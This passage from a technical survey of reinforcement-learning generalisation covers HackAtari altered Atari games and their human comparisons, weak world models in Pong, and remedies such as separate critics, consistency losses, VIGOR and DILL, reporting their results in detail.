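Masking can also remove information the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks blanked out the river. Masked agents still scored about 8,000, slightly more than the unmasked agents' 7,849. When the researchers replaced the river with a straight channel, the unmasked agents' score fell to 6,689 and the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents had apparently learned the river's usual course by playing, which helps only if the course stays the same. A mask that removes one unreliable cue can therefore make an agent depend on another. Blüml and colleagues also found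 that masking helped much less when a game's rules changed than when its colours changed.

### High scores with a poor model of the ball

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and train on its predictions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) examined five such agents. Four played Pong well, but the world models of all five lost or misplaced the ball.

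The researchers froze each world model and connected it to a separate PPO policy trained in the real game. The policy chose each action based on the latest generated image, and the model then generated the next image. The ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle. In one model, the paddle did not respond properly to the agent's actions. The images looked consistent when each agent's original policy chose the actions. The models had evidently become accurate mainly in situations that their own policies produced, much as an agent in the icy T-maze learned only what its usual routes required.

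Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. The first two columns of numbers below show the scores. The last two come from a separate experiment, in which they trained new world models on a fixed set of recorded games, with and without an extra penalty for errors in the pixels around the ball. The ball occupies so few pixels that a model can omit it with little effect on its average error.

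| World model | Original agent | New policy in its frozen model | New model, usual training | New model, extra ball penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The penalty helped in four of the five cases, so poor modelling of the ball was part of the problem. It did not help STORM, whose main fault was its response to actions. Even the best of the new policies lost on average. The results for the original agents come from one training run each, but the pattern also appears in other games. For the four designs tested on a standard set of 26 Atari games, policies trained in frozen models did worse in at least 22.

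Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model can be useful in training without being a reliable simulator. It may only need to generate plausible variations on recent play, while fresh data from the real game keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. Two agents clearly got worse and a third got somewhat worse. Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so the explanation is at best partial.

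A high score is thus weak evidence that an agent's model of the game is accurate. The agents' representations may still include the ball, because a new policy can also fail when the model predicts the ball's next position incorrectly. To return the ball, the four strong agents could be relying on the ball itself or on the opponent's paddle. Hiding the opponent would show which they use.

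## Simplified Atari games: where agents fail and people improve

Delfosse and colleagues found the opponent-paddle shortcut in one game, using an agent whose decisions they could read. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures across many Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 games. They trained agents on the original games and tested them on altered versions without further training. Most of the alterations they tested were meant to make the game easier. Agents usually did much worse on the altered versions, while people usually did better.

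### Earlier tests on altered games

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote their own version of Amidar for *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The player walks along a grid of lines, avoids five enemies and earns points for each line segment covered for the first time. The researchers trained DQN agents from the normal start, then began games in positions that no sequence of moves could have produced. In one example, filling in a single segment beforehand cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although the level was slightly closer to completion. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any segment.

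The agent did worst in positions whose last-layer representations were furthest from those of the training positions. Starting each training game with 50 random actions, which made the agent's experience more varied, almost doubled its score in the altered games. Training until the score stopped rising made generalisation slightly worse.

In the same year, Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling reported that DQN agents transferred poorly to other modes of the games they had trained on. Blüml and colleagues point out that such tests used harder versions. The added difficulty may explain a drop in score, and people would probably score lower too. Blüml's team therefore looked for versions in which people do at least as well as in the original game.

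### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's working memory while the game runs. To alter Pong, the researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. HackAtari checks this value and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still from when it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The rest of the game is unchanged.

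The same technique can stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, or remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. In Space Invaders it moves the player's shields one or three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice. Other edits change the colours of players, balls or bricks.

### What the agents scored

The main comparison covers 17 games, each with one to four altered versions. The paper gives the total number of altered versions as both 30 and 32, and its appendix lists 32. The agents that learned from pixels were DQN, three of its relatives (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. Here IMPALA means the complete training algorithm, whereas in the Sonic experiments it meant the network designed for that algorithm. The agents trained for 200 million frames and then played 30 episodes in each setting. The scores below are averages of the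 middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of extreme games.

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play:

change = [(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

Here S and S′ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in each. A change of −100% means the agent is no better than random play in the altered game. In Freeway, for example, PPO's score fell from 31 to 7.6 when the cars stopped. Random play scores 0 in the original game and 0.5 in the altered one, so the change is (7.1 − 31)/31, or −77%.

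The researchers compared agents with people on one altered version of each of 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. Applying the formula to the appendix scores shows that PPO did so in 13. The paper states that all the other pixel-based algorithms lost more than IMPALA, which is true overall but not in every game. In Amidar, i-DQN kept 79% of its performance, while IMPALA kept 17%.

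The table shows eight of the 15 versions, sorted by what changes. Each entry gives the score in the original game and then in the altered one.

| Kind of change | Altered version | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Boxing, player in red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Appearance | Breakout, paddle and ball in red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Layout | Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
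| Layout | Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Rules | Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Rules | Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Rules | Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Rules | Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

One of IMPALA's ten losses was in Bowling, even though its score rose from 45 to 62 in the altered version, which leaves only the top two pins. Random play scores 90 in that version, so the formula counts the result as a loss.

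It is unclear why IMPALA held up better than PPO. According to the main text, every pixel-based agent except IMPALA used the small NatureCNN network, which would be a natural explanation. But according to the appendix, PPO used an IMPALA-style encoder, and if that is right, the difference must come from the training. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may help, but they did not test this.

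### How people did

The researchers recruited people online and assigned each person one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The paper reports that 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but another passage gives the number as 134. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

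Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different, and slightly in Bank Heist. The Bank Heist version is hard to call a simplification because it replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player. All the pixel-based agents tested on it scored zero.

Some of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone played the altered version last and no comparison group played the original twice. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. Participants may also have known what to expect, because the example instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped. However, they were also asked to identify the change.

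The rise is clear in Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, where the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap. Part of the rise in Asterix comes from the scoring. The altered version lets the player control Obelix, and random play then scores nine times as much as before, while people scored 15 times as much. In Boxing, Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, the participants were already close to random play, so their scores had little room to fall.

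Practice alone is unlikely to explain why people doubled their score in Freeway and scored five times as much in Kangaroo. For these games, at least, the study supports the claim that the altered version is easier for a person who has learned the original. Whether it should also be easier for an agent depends on what was changed in the game.

### Recoloured players and shifted shields

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The colour changes support this best, because they fit the strict definition of observational overfitting. PPO beat its Boxing opponent by 99 points in the original game but lost by 1 point when its own player was recoloured red. These agents receive greyscale images, so a new colour only makes the player lighter or darker.

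Recolouring River Raid had the largest effect of this kind. The five pixel-based agents tested scored between 11,251 and 17,421 points in the original game. With the new colours they scored between 234 and 721, less than the 1,475 points of random play.

Even these failures differ from those in the coloured-door maze, where colour indicated the door's position. In Boxing, the player's colour never varied during training and only identified which figure was the player. The agent may fail because its encoder finds the player by brightness, a cue that stops working when the colour changes, or because the encoder responds badly to an input it has never received. The tests do not distinguish these explanations.

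Not every recolouring lowers an agent's score. When all the bricks in Breakout were red, PPO scored 413 instead of 391, and DQN scored 144 instead of 123. Beylier and colleagues had found that recolouring the bricks severely harmed their DQN agents' performance, so the effect may depend on the colour or the particular agent.

Shifting the shields in Space Invaders is almost entirely a visual change. Shields block shots, so their position is part of the game's state, but moving them by three pixels barely changes the best way to play. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel and to 475 when they moved by three. PPO was unaffected by the one-pixel shift and lost about a fifth of its performance with the three-pixel shift.

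In the original game the shields always start in the same place, so an agent could use them as landmarks for where to stand or when to shoot, much as the robot in the corridor used the poster. This would explain why such a small shift matters. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether DQN's movements shift with the shields.

### Stopped cars and missing monkeys

When the rules change, a lower score is much weaker evidence that the agent relies on a false visual cue. For this reason, Witty and colleagues kept the rules fixed in their main tests, and they suggest that performance under new rules is better described as transfer learning. An agent trained only with moving cars has had no chance to learn that parked cars are harmless, though a person would know this at once.

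In Freeway, PPO's score fell to 8 in the version that people played, which stops all the cars and moves some of them to fixed positions. In another version, which stops the cars at the edge, the same agents scored 39, more than in the original game, so the lack of movement alone cannot explain the low score. Perhaps the agent waits when a car is close and gets stuck in front of a parked one. If so, the failure would not involve a spurious feature in the usual sense, because waiting for a car to pass is sensible in the original game.

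The altered version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys, which are the agent's main source of points. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey at the top of the screen, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritise the punching over reaching the joey, so they have little to do once the monkeys are gone. The agents had responded correctly to the reward in training, where PPO scored nearly 30 times as much as people did. They fail because the game's score differs from the goal that a person would infer from the story.

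Seaquest is similar. A submarine earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers, and the altered version removes the enemies. PPO's score fell from 1,836 to 0, while the human score rose from 2,626 to 12,192, presumably because people could rescue divers safely. The PPO agents had evidently not learned to complete a rescue without enemies present, which is a gap in their skills regardless of which visual features they relied on.

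The Pong rule change is the only one for which other evidence already points to a specific false cue, the opponent's position. PPO, DQN and three DQN variants all went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's winning margin fell only from 9 points to 6, so it probably relied less on the opponent's position, although it was also a weaker player to start with.

Elsewhere, an agent may fail because it keeps to its usual routine and has little experience of anything else, as in the icy T-maze. The Amidar experiments also show that an altered version of a game can look easy and still be hard to learn. Witty and colleagues trained new agents directly in each of five altered versions. In four of them, the new agents earned between 74% and 94% of the original agent's reward. In the fifth, which removed between one and four of the enemies, they earned 14%, so a low score there is weak evidence about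 generalisation.

Blüml and colleagues trained all their agents only on the original games, so the study has no agents trained on the altered games for comparison. Without them, nobody can calculate the generalisation regret or divide it between the encoder and the decision head. The human scores show that a good strategy exists in most of the altered games, but not that the same algorithm would find it.

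### Agents that receive objects

Six more agents help narrow down the causes. All trained with PPO and received the objects on the screen instead of the full image. Some used OCCAM, which masks everything except the objects, and others received lists of object properties or of relations between objects. The masked agents trained for only 40 million frames, so their absolute scores are not directly comparable with those of the pixel-based agents.

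Colour changes had little effect on most of these agents. When the player in Boxing turned red, five of the six scored within a point of their original results. The sixth, whose masks keep the original pixels inside each object's box, fell from 94 to 80. The same agent fell from 216 to 99 in Breakout when the paddle and ball changed colour, while an agent whose masks fill every box with the same value scored 259 before the change and 256 after. Both agents' masks showed where the objects were, so most of the difference probably came from the colour inside the boxes.

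Changes to the gameplay, however, lowered the agents' scores sharply. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between floating pieces of ice. The best of the six agents scored 2,821 in the original game and 60 when the ice was aligned and still. In Bank Heist, the six agents scored between 720 and 1,192 in the original game, but none scored more than 108 with the additional police cars. The agents had probably learned responses that fitted only the situations they had practised. Failure to detect objects cannot be the main cause, because these agents did not have to find the objects in an image.

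The agents built on concept bottlenecks, which choose actions with readable decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. But some of them started from lower scores. In Boxing, they lost nothing but scored only 51, compared with PPO's 99. They also failed in several of the altered games, so readable concepts make a policy easier to inspect but don't guarantee that it generalises.

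To examine more directly what an encoder has learned, Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of their Amidar agents and retrained the later layers for 25 million steps in a version where the enemies moved differently. The agents that coped best with small alterations did not consistently learn the new version best. Good performance without retraining therefore does not reliably predict how useful a frozen encoder will be to a new decision head.

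### Coordinates measured from the player

Giving an agent the objects does not settle how it should describe their positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared positions measured from the corner of the screen with positions measured from the player. In the second system, a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player has the same coordinates wherever the two are. If the whole picture moves by an amount b, an object at p and a player at q move to p + b and q + b, and the relative position stays the same:

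(p + b) − (q + b) = p − q

Agents trained on 13 games were tested on ten HackAtari versions. One type of network lost 30% of its performance when it used screen coordinates, but only 4% when coordinates were measured from the player. For another type, the losses were 62% and 7%. Someone has to choose the reference object, and that choice can greatly affect performance. In a separate game of tag, an agent made 22.4 catches per episode with positions measured from the player, but only 0.7 with positions measured from an irrelevant moving object.

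The ordinary PPO agent that learned from pixels also lost only 7% on the ten versions, which seems to contradict the earlier study. Much of the difference may come from the choice of versions. The Pong version in this set removes the opponent from the list of objects but leaves it on the screen, so the change cannot affect an agent that learns from pixels. None of the ten versions changes the colours. The average also leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so an agent could fail completely in two of the ten games with little effect on the average.

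The two teams got different results even on a version of the game that both tested. When the boxers swapped positions, the scores of Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents fell from 99 to 57, while those of Derstroff and colleagues' agents went from 92 to 91. The first team trained its agents for 200 million frames and the second for 40 million. Longer training may have made the first team's agents more specialised, as it did slightly in Amidar, but the agents may also have differed in other ways.

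A separate test changed only the game's appearance by trimming part of the empty border around the screen, which shifted the picture without hiding any of the game. The PPO agent that had lost 7% on the HackAtari versions lost 88% when the picture shifted. The agents with player-based coordinates lost at most 5%, but this follows from how those coordinates are calculated, because a shift does not change the agents' input.

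### Rebuilding the games

Memory editing can change only what the console keeps in its memory. The ladders in Kangaroo, for example, are not stored there, so HackAtari cannot move them. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change a game's rules, objects or rewards directly in its code. The rewritten games also run much faster, and a PPO agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. This speed makes it practical to train new agents on the altered versions, a comparison missing from the HackAtari study.

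The tests published so far follow the older design. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse in most altered versions, including simplified ones and some that only replaced the pictures of objects. The paper is more cautious than its predecessor about what such losses mean, warning that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. It recommends reporting changes of appearance, rules and reward separately.

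## Procgen backgrounds: how training can remove irrelevant features

Testing an agent on altered games can show that it relies on appearance, but removing that reliance requires a change in training. One cause that designers can address is the value head. Raileanu and Fergus argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that predicting future reward accurately can require features that are irrelevant to choosing actions, and that an encoder shared by the value and policy heads passes those features to the policy.

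### Two levels that begin alike

Their main example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it earns the only reward, 10 points. Two training levels begin with the agent, platform and bombs in equivalent positions, one against a black background and the other against a blue one. The agent should move right in both. But a trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and needs 50 for the blue one. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening positions therefore differ in value:

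black level: 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76

blue level: 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51

The opening image does not show how long the level is, so the critic can predict both values correctly only if it recognises the level. The background makes this easy. It is a spurious feature for the critic, because a black background does not make a level short, and it is irrelevant to the actor.

The difference of 0.25 points is small, but PPO averaged only 7.3 points on its training levels, so it failed in more than a quarter of its attempts. Some levels are presumably harder than others, so training would push the critic more strongly to distinguish them.

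Raileanu and Fergus also tracked the critic's predictions during a Ninja level. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the predicted value rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. They were less accurate, but this agent averaged 8.8 points on new levels, compared with 5.9 for the first.

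In most Procgen games, agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and better scores on new levels. The number of levels could explain both results, because a larger set is harder for the critic to memorise and gives the actor more varied practice. The correlation therefore does not prove that accurate value prediction causes poor generalisation.

### Separating the critic from the actor

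The obvious repair is to give each head its own network. Karl Cobbe and colleagues had already tried this and found that agents learned far worse, with no sign of progress in many games. The actor's corrections are sparse and noisy, so an encoder that learns from images also needs the steadier signal that value prediction provides. Raileanu and Fergus therefore replace that signal with another one. Their method has three parts:

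1. A separate network predicts the value, and none of its corrections reach the actor's encoder.
2. The actor's network gets a second head, which predicts the advantage of an action over the agent's usual behaviour.
3. A penalty discourages the actor's encoder from representing how far the episode has progressed.

The Ninja example shows why the advantage is a better target. Suppose the agent does nothing for one step and then continues as before. The reward arrives one step later, so the advantage of doing nothing is

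0.999V − V = −0.001V

where V is the value of the opening position. This is −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The values differ by 0.25 but the advantages by only 0.00025, so predicting the advantage gives the encoder almost no reason to distinguish the levels.

The penalty uses another small network, called a discriminator. It receives the encoder's outputs for two images from the same episode and estimates the probability p that the first image came earlier. While the discriminator learns to make this estimate accurate, the encoder learns to minimise

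−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This quantity is smallest at p = ½, when the discriminator can only guess. In principle, the penalty should also discourage reliance on the timer in Sonic or the frame counter in Pong, because both reveal the order of two images. It could hurt performance in tasks where the right action depends on progress, such as whether the agent has already collected a key. Raileanu and Fergus accept that the penalty won't help with every problem. They expect the largest gains where the agent sees only part of a level and levels vary in length.

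### Results in Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. They call the method DAAC without the penalty and IDAAC with it. The comparison includes UCB-DrAC, which selects among several image augmentations, and PPG, a method by Cobbe and colleagues that trains the policy and the value function in separate phases. Scores are relative to PPO, which counts as 100, and have standard deviations of about 6 to 8:

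| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best in training but not on new levels, which fits the argument that learning well and generalising well can require different things. The penalty added only 1.4 points on new levels, well within the variation between runs, so most of the improvement came from the separate critic and the advantage head.

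IDAAC's gains over PPO vary widely between games. On new levels, it scored about five times as much as PPO in BigFish and four and a half times as much in Plunder, but the median improvement across the 16 games was about 36%. In Plunder, PPO scored only 6.1 even on its training levels, while IDAAC scored 24.6, so most of IDAAC's gain in that game came from better learning rather than better generalisation.

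In Maze, by contrast, IDAAC had a smaller generalisation gap than PPO (0.8 points against 3.6) mainly because its training score was lower (6.4 against 9.1). On new mazes, IDAAC scored 5.6 and PPO 5.5.

Two variants of DAAC give more direct evidence about the value head. In one, the actor's network predicted the value instead of the advantage, and in the other, a single network predicted both. DAAC did better than either variant in most games, so value prediction seems to harm an encoder that the actor uses. Since DAAC also did better on the training levels, this comparison does not show how much of the harm comes from backgrounds.

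Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 images from training levels of Ninja, Jumper and Climber and made ten versions of each with different backgrounds. The representations of DAAC and IDAAC changed less across backgrounds than those of PPO and PPG agents trained on the same number of levels. The action probabilities, however, showed no significant difference between methods. Raileanu and Fergus point out that this measure can mislead because some actions have the same effect. It is still unclear whether a less background-dependent representation made the agents' choices more robust.

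*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the general idea, finding that separate actor and critic encoders specialise in different information and that the actor benefits from objectives that favour information common to all levels. However, separation can be harmful if it makes the critic less accurate, because an inaccurate critic can destabilise the actor's training (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview).

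A separate critic removes only the pressure to encode features that help predict reward. In the coloured-door maze, the colour also helps the actor choose where to go, so training would still favour keeping it in the actor's own encoder.

### The distance between two images of the same state

Backgrounds are easier to study in isolation in simulated control tasks, because researchers can replace the scenery behind a robot without changing its movements. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) derive a limit on how much return an agent can lose when the scenery changes.

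Let x be the training image of a state and x′ an altered image of the same state, and let d be the largest distance between the encoder's outputs for any such pair:

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ d

Suppose the decision head is smooth, so that a change of size d in its input changes the action by at most L_H·d. Suppose also that a change in the action changes the reward by at most L_R times as much. The reward at each step then changes by at most L_R·L_H·d, and over an episode

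change in return ≤ L_R·L_H·d·(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ)

where T is the last step. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the sum in brackets is almost exactly 100. If L_R = 1, L_H = 2 and d = 0.01, the change in return is at most 2 points. The full version adds terms for changes in the rules and the starting state, and for the limited number of training episodes.

Lyu and colleagues emphasise d because a designer cannot control how the test environment's rules or starting states differ. They conclude that the gap can be small only if d is small. But the formula is an upper limit, so it shows that a small d is sufficient, not that it is necessary. If the head ignores the part of the representation that changes, the agent loses nothing however large d is. A small d also does not guarantee good play. An encoder that gives the same output for every image has d = 0 but is useless, so Lyu and colleagues add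 that the agent must first perform well in training.

The proof also compares the rewards for the two images along the same sequence of states. In a real test, a different action leads to a different next state, so errors can accumulate. Accounting for this adds another term that depends on d. The term is zero when d is zero, so the main conclusion still holds, but the loss can be larger than the formula gives. The smoothness assumptions also suit a walking robot better than a game in which touching an enemy ends the level.

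#### What the experiments showed

Lyu and colleagues compared six training methods on tasks such as making a simulated figure walk. They recorded trained agents in the original environment, changed the colours or put videos in the background, and measured how much each agent's representation and action changed for the same state. DrQ, which uses mild augmentation and often fails in altered environments, generally had the largest changes in both. SODA and SVEA, which use stronger augmentation, and PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs, generally had small changes.

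The pattern did not hold in a task where the figure only has to stand. In two of the three altered versions, DrQ's representation changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more. Its head was evidently more sensitive to changes in the representation. Lyu and colleagues therefore consider the change in action a better measure for comparing methods.

Another reason to prefer it is that d depends on the representation's scale. If a designer halves every number in the representation and doubles the head's first-layer weights, the agent behaves exactly as before, but d halves. The distance is therefore most meaningful when researchers track it for one agent or compare encoders whose outputs have the same scale.

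### How augmentation and consistency losses work

Image augmentation randomly alters training images but keeps the network's target action or value the same. A *random shift* moves the image by a few pixels, a *random overlay* blends it with an unrelated picture, and a *random convolution* changes its colours and textures. The network performs better if it relies on features that survive these changes, so its representations of the original and altered images tend to become more similar as a side effect.

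A consistency loss reduces the distance directly, by adding a penalty such as

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

to the training objective. Designers usually treat the representation of the original image as a fixed target. The reward objective still requires the agent to act differently in different situations, which discourages the encoder from satisfying the penalty by giving every image the same output.

The example of the obstacle and the poster shows what the penalty does. Suppose the encoder outputs a·x + b·z, where x is the signal from the obstacle and z the signal from the poster. If the augmentation changes only the poster's signal, by an amount n, the penalty is b²n². It is zero only at b = 0, and the agent can still steer by the obstacle. If the augmentation also changes the obstacle's signal, by an independent random amount m with an average of zero, the average penalty is

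a²·(average of m²) + b²·(average of n²)

and training now pushes down the weight on the obstacle as well. The penalty treats everything the augmentation changes as irrelevant.

Strong augmentation can also make learning unstable. Many algorithms train the value function towards targets calculated from its own earlier predictions, and altered images make those targets noisier. According to Bertoin and colleagues, SVEA avoids this by using augmented images for the prediction but not for the target. SODA uses augmentation in a separate consistency loss instead of the reward objective.

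Bertoin and colleagues' own method, SGQN, uses a saliency map of the value function to choose what to ignore. It masks the pixels that the map ranks as unimportant and penalises any resulting change in the predicted value. It also trains the encoder to reproduce the map from an augmented image. The method assumes that the first maps are reasonably good. This may not hold in a game like Ninja, because a critic that recognises levels by their backgrounds would produce maps that highlight the backgrounds, so the mask would preserve them.

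### Consistency in agents that plan ahead

An agent that plans with a learned model encodes the current image and then predicts several future representations, each from the one before, so an error in the first can grow. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem in TD-MPC2, one such agent. The researchers trained agents from reward in environments with ordinary backgrounds, then tested them without further training under seven kinds of visual change.

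VIGOR alters half of each training batch mildly, with a random shift, and the other half strongly, with a random shift and an overlay. One consistency loss trains the model to predict, from both kinds of image, the representations of the mildly altered images that follow. A second trains the encoder to produce matching outputs for mildly and strongly altered versions of the same image.

The tests used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. The table gives average returns over ten runs under changed visuals. SRM, the strongest competing method, learns without a model of the environment and masks parts of the image's frequency spectrum.

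| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

VIGOR beat SRM by 3.4% in the Control Suite and 43.6% in Robosuite. The Robosuite figure depends heavily on the best results. When Park and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the scores, the lead fell to 16.2% and the confidence intervals overlapped. VIGOR's improvement over TD-MPC2 is much clearer. Its Robosuite score was more than three times as high, although the two agents learned at similar speeds in the original environments.

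TD-MPC2 had the lowest average of all nine methods on both sets of tasks, but the same planner had coped well with visual changes when it used frozen DINOv2 features. Planning therefore does not determine robustness by itself, and the encoder matters a great deal.

In tests on two tasks from each set, an agent trained with the same augmentation as VIGOR but neither loss reached 76% of VIGOR's score in the Control Suite and 33% in Robosuite. Removing only the loss on predictions gave 89% and 46%, while removing only the loss on the encoder gave 93% and 88%. Errors that grow during planning therefore seem to be the larger problem in Robosuite. An agent trained only on strongly augmented images reached 48% of VIGOR's score in the Control Suite.

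Park and colleagues also added VIGOR to DreamerV3, which learns its policy from imagined episodes. The average return rose from 635.3 to 767.8 in the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 in Robosuite. VIGOR also worked with random convolutions and with SRM's masking, so they describe its robustness as independent of the choice of augmentation. But all three augmentations change the look of the scene while leaving its geometry largely intact, and camera rotations remained difficult for the agent.

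### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

Consistency can also reduce reliance on spurious cues in policies trained without reward. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, from September 2026, presents DILL, a method for robot policies that take an image and a written instruction and learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The results therefore do not show how well DILL would work for policies trained with reward.

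DILL first trains two encoders on about 158,000 recorded robot episodes, with artificial changes to viewpoint, scenery, camera and image quality. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different appearances, while the domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips with the same appearance. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the two encoders' outputs. The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames, and another loss penalises information about appearance in the policy's representation of the present.

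One experiment creates a spurious feature deliberately. During training on the test tasks, the robot sees one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. The researchers then swap the viewpoints. They measure success at the requested task and the "shortcut degree", which is how often the robot instead performs a task from the group it used to see from that side:

| Policy | Success | Shortcut degree |
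|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 0.73 |
| Predicts future outputs that mix task and appearance | 0 | 0.65 |
| Predicts future outputs of the task encoder | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The robot trained only by imitation usually performed the wrong task competently, much like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Predicting the future helped only when the predicted quantity did not depend on viewpoint.

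In a broader test that changed the camera, lighting, background and image noise, DILL succeeded in 69.1% of attempts. A policy with the same network and the same altered training data, but only the imitation objective, succeeded in 38.2%. The two did almost equally well on the original tasks (81.6% and 82.0%), so the training objective accounts for the difference. The best competing policy, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 57.7%. It did better than DILL under new lighting and backgrounds, but when the camera moved it succeeded in only 10.4% of attempts, compared with 68.4% for DILL.

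The test changes resemble those used to train the encoders. Experiments on a real robot added shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter. DILL succeeded in 82.0% of these attempts, compared with 64.0% for the imitation-only policy. With colours and viewpoints swapped, DILL raised success from 29.7% to 80.2% and eliminated the shortcut. A version that predicted the task encoder's present output instead of its future output reached 83.3%, so predicting future output was not necessary for removing this shortcut.

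### Matching the remedy to the error

Augmentation and consistency losses suit over-specific representations. In the Pong experiment with decorative images, a designer could generate many patterns for the same ball and paddle positions and penalise differences between the encoder's outputs. The full-screen agent's encoder already kept the ball, so once the patterns no longer affected the representation, it would probably contain the information the head needs.

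These methods cannot add a critical feature that the encoder has left out. An encoder that omits the coin in CoinRun is perfectly consistent, because its output is the same wherever the coin is. To represent the coin, the encoder needs training data or an extra objective that makes the coin matter. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour. Shrinking the representation does not help either, because the designer cannot choose which information is removed.

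Invariance can even turn an over-specific representation into an under-specific one. Randomly recolouring the key and door should help in the coloured-door maze, since the agent would see red, green and blue doors in every position. The same augmentation would remove information the agent needs in the T-maze, where the colour of the signal determines the right goal. Bertoin and Rachelson acknowledge that altering an image can pair it with the wrong action, though they expect the benefits to outweigh this in most cases. The DILL paper warns that a background pattern can be a false cue in one setting and part of the task in another, so removing it everywhere may reduce performance somewhat.

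Recolouring works in the coloured-door maze because the designer already knows that colour is irrelevant, which the agent cannot learn from the training mazes. DILL's designers make a similar choice when they treat two viewpoints of one clip as the same task, as does a person who deletes the opponent from a concept-bottleneck agent's list of objects. Without such knowledge, the agent needs new data in which the spurious feature and the critical one do not always occur together.

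General-purpose augmentation often fails to provide that. In ordinary Pong, blending each frame with a photograph would leave the opponent's paddle level with the ball, so a consistency loss would not train the agent to rely on one rather than the other.
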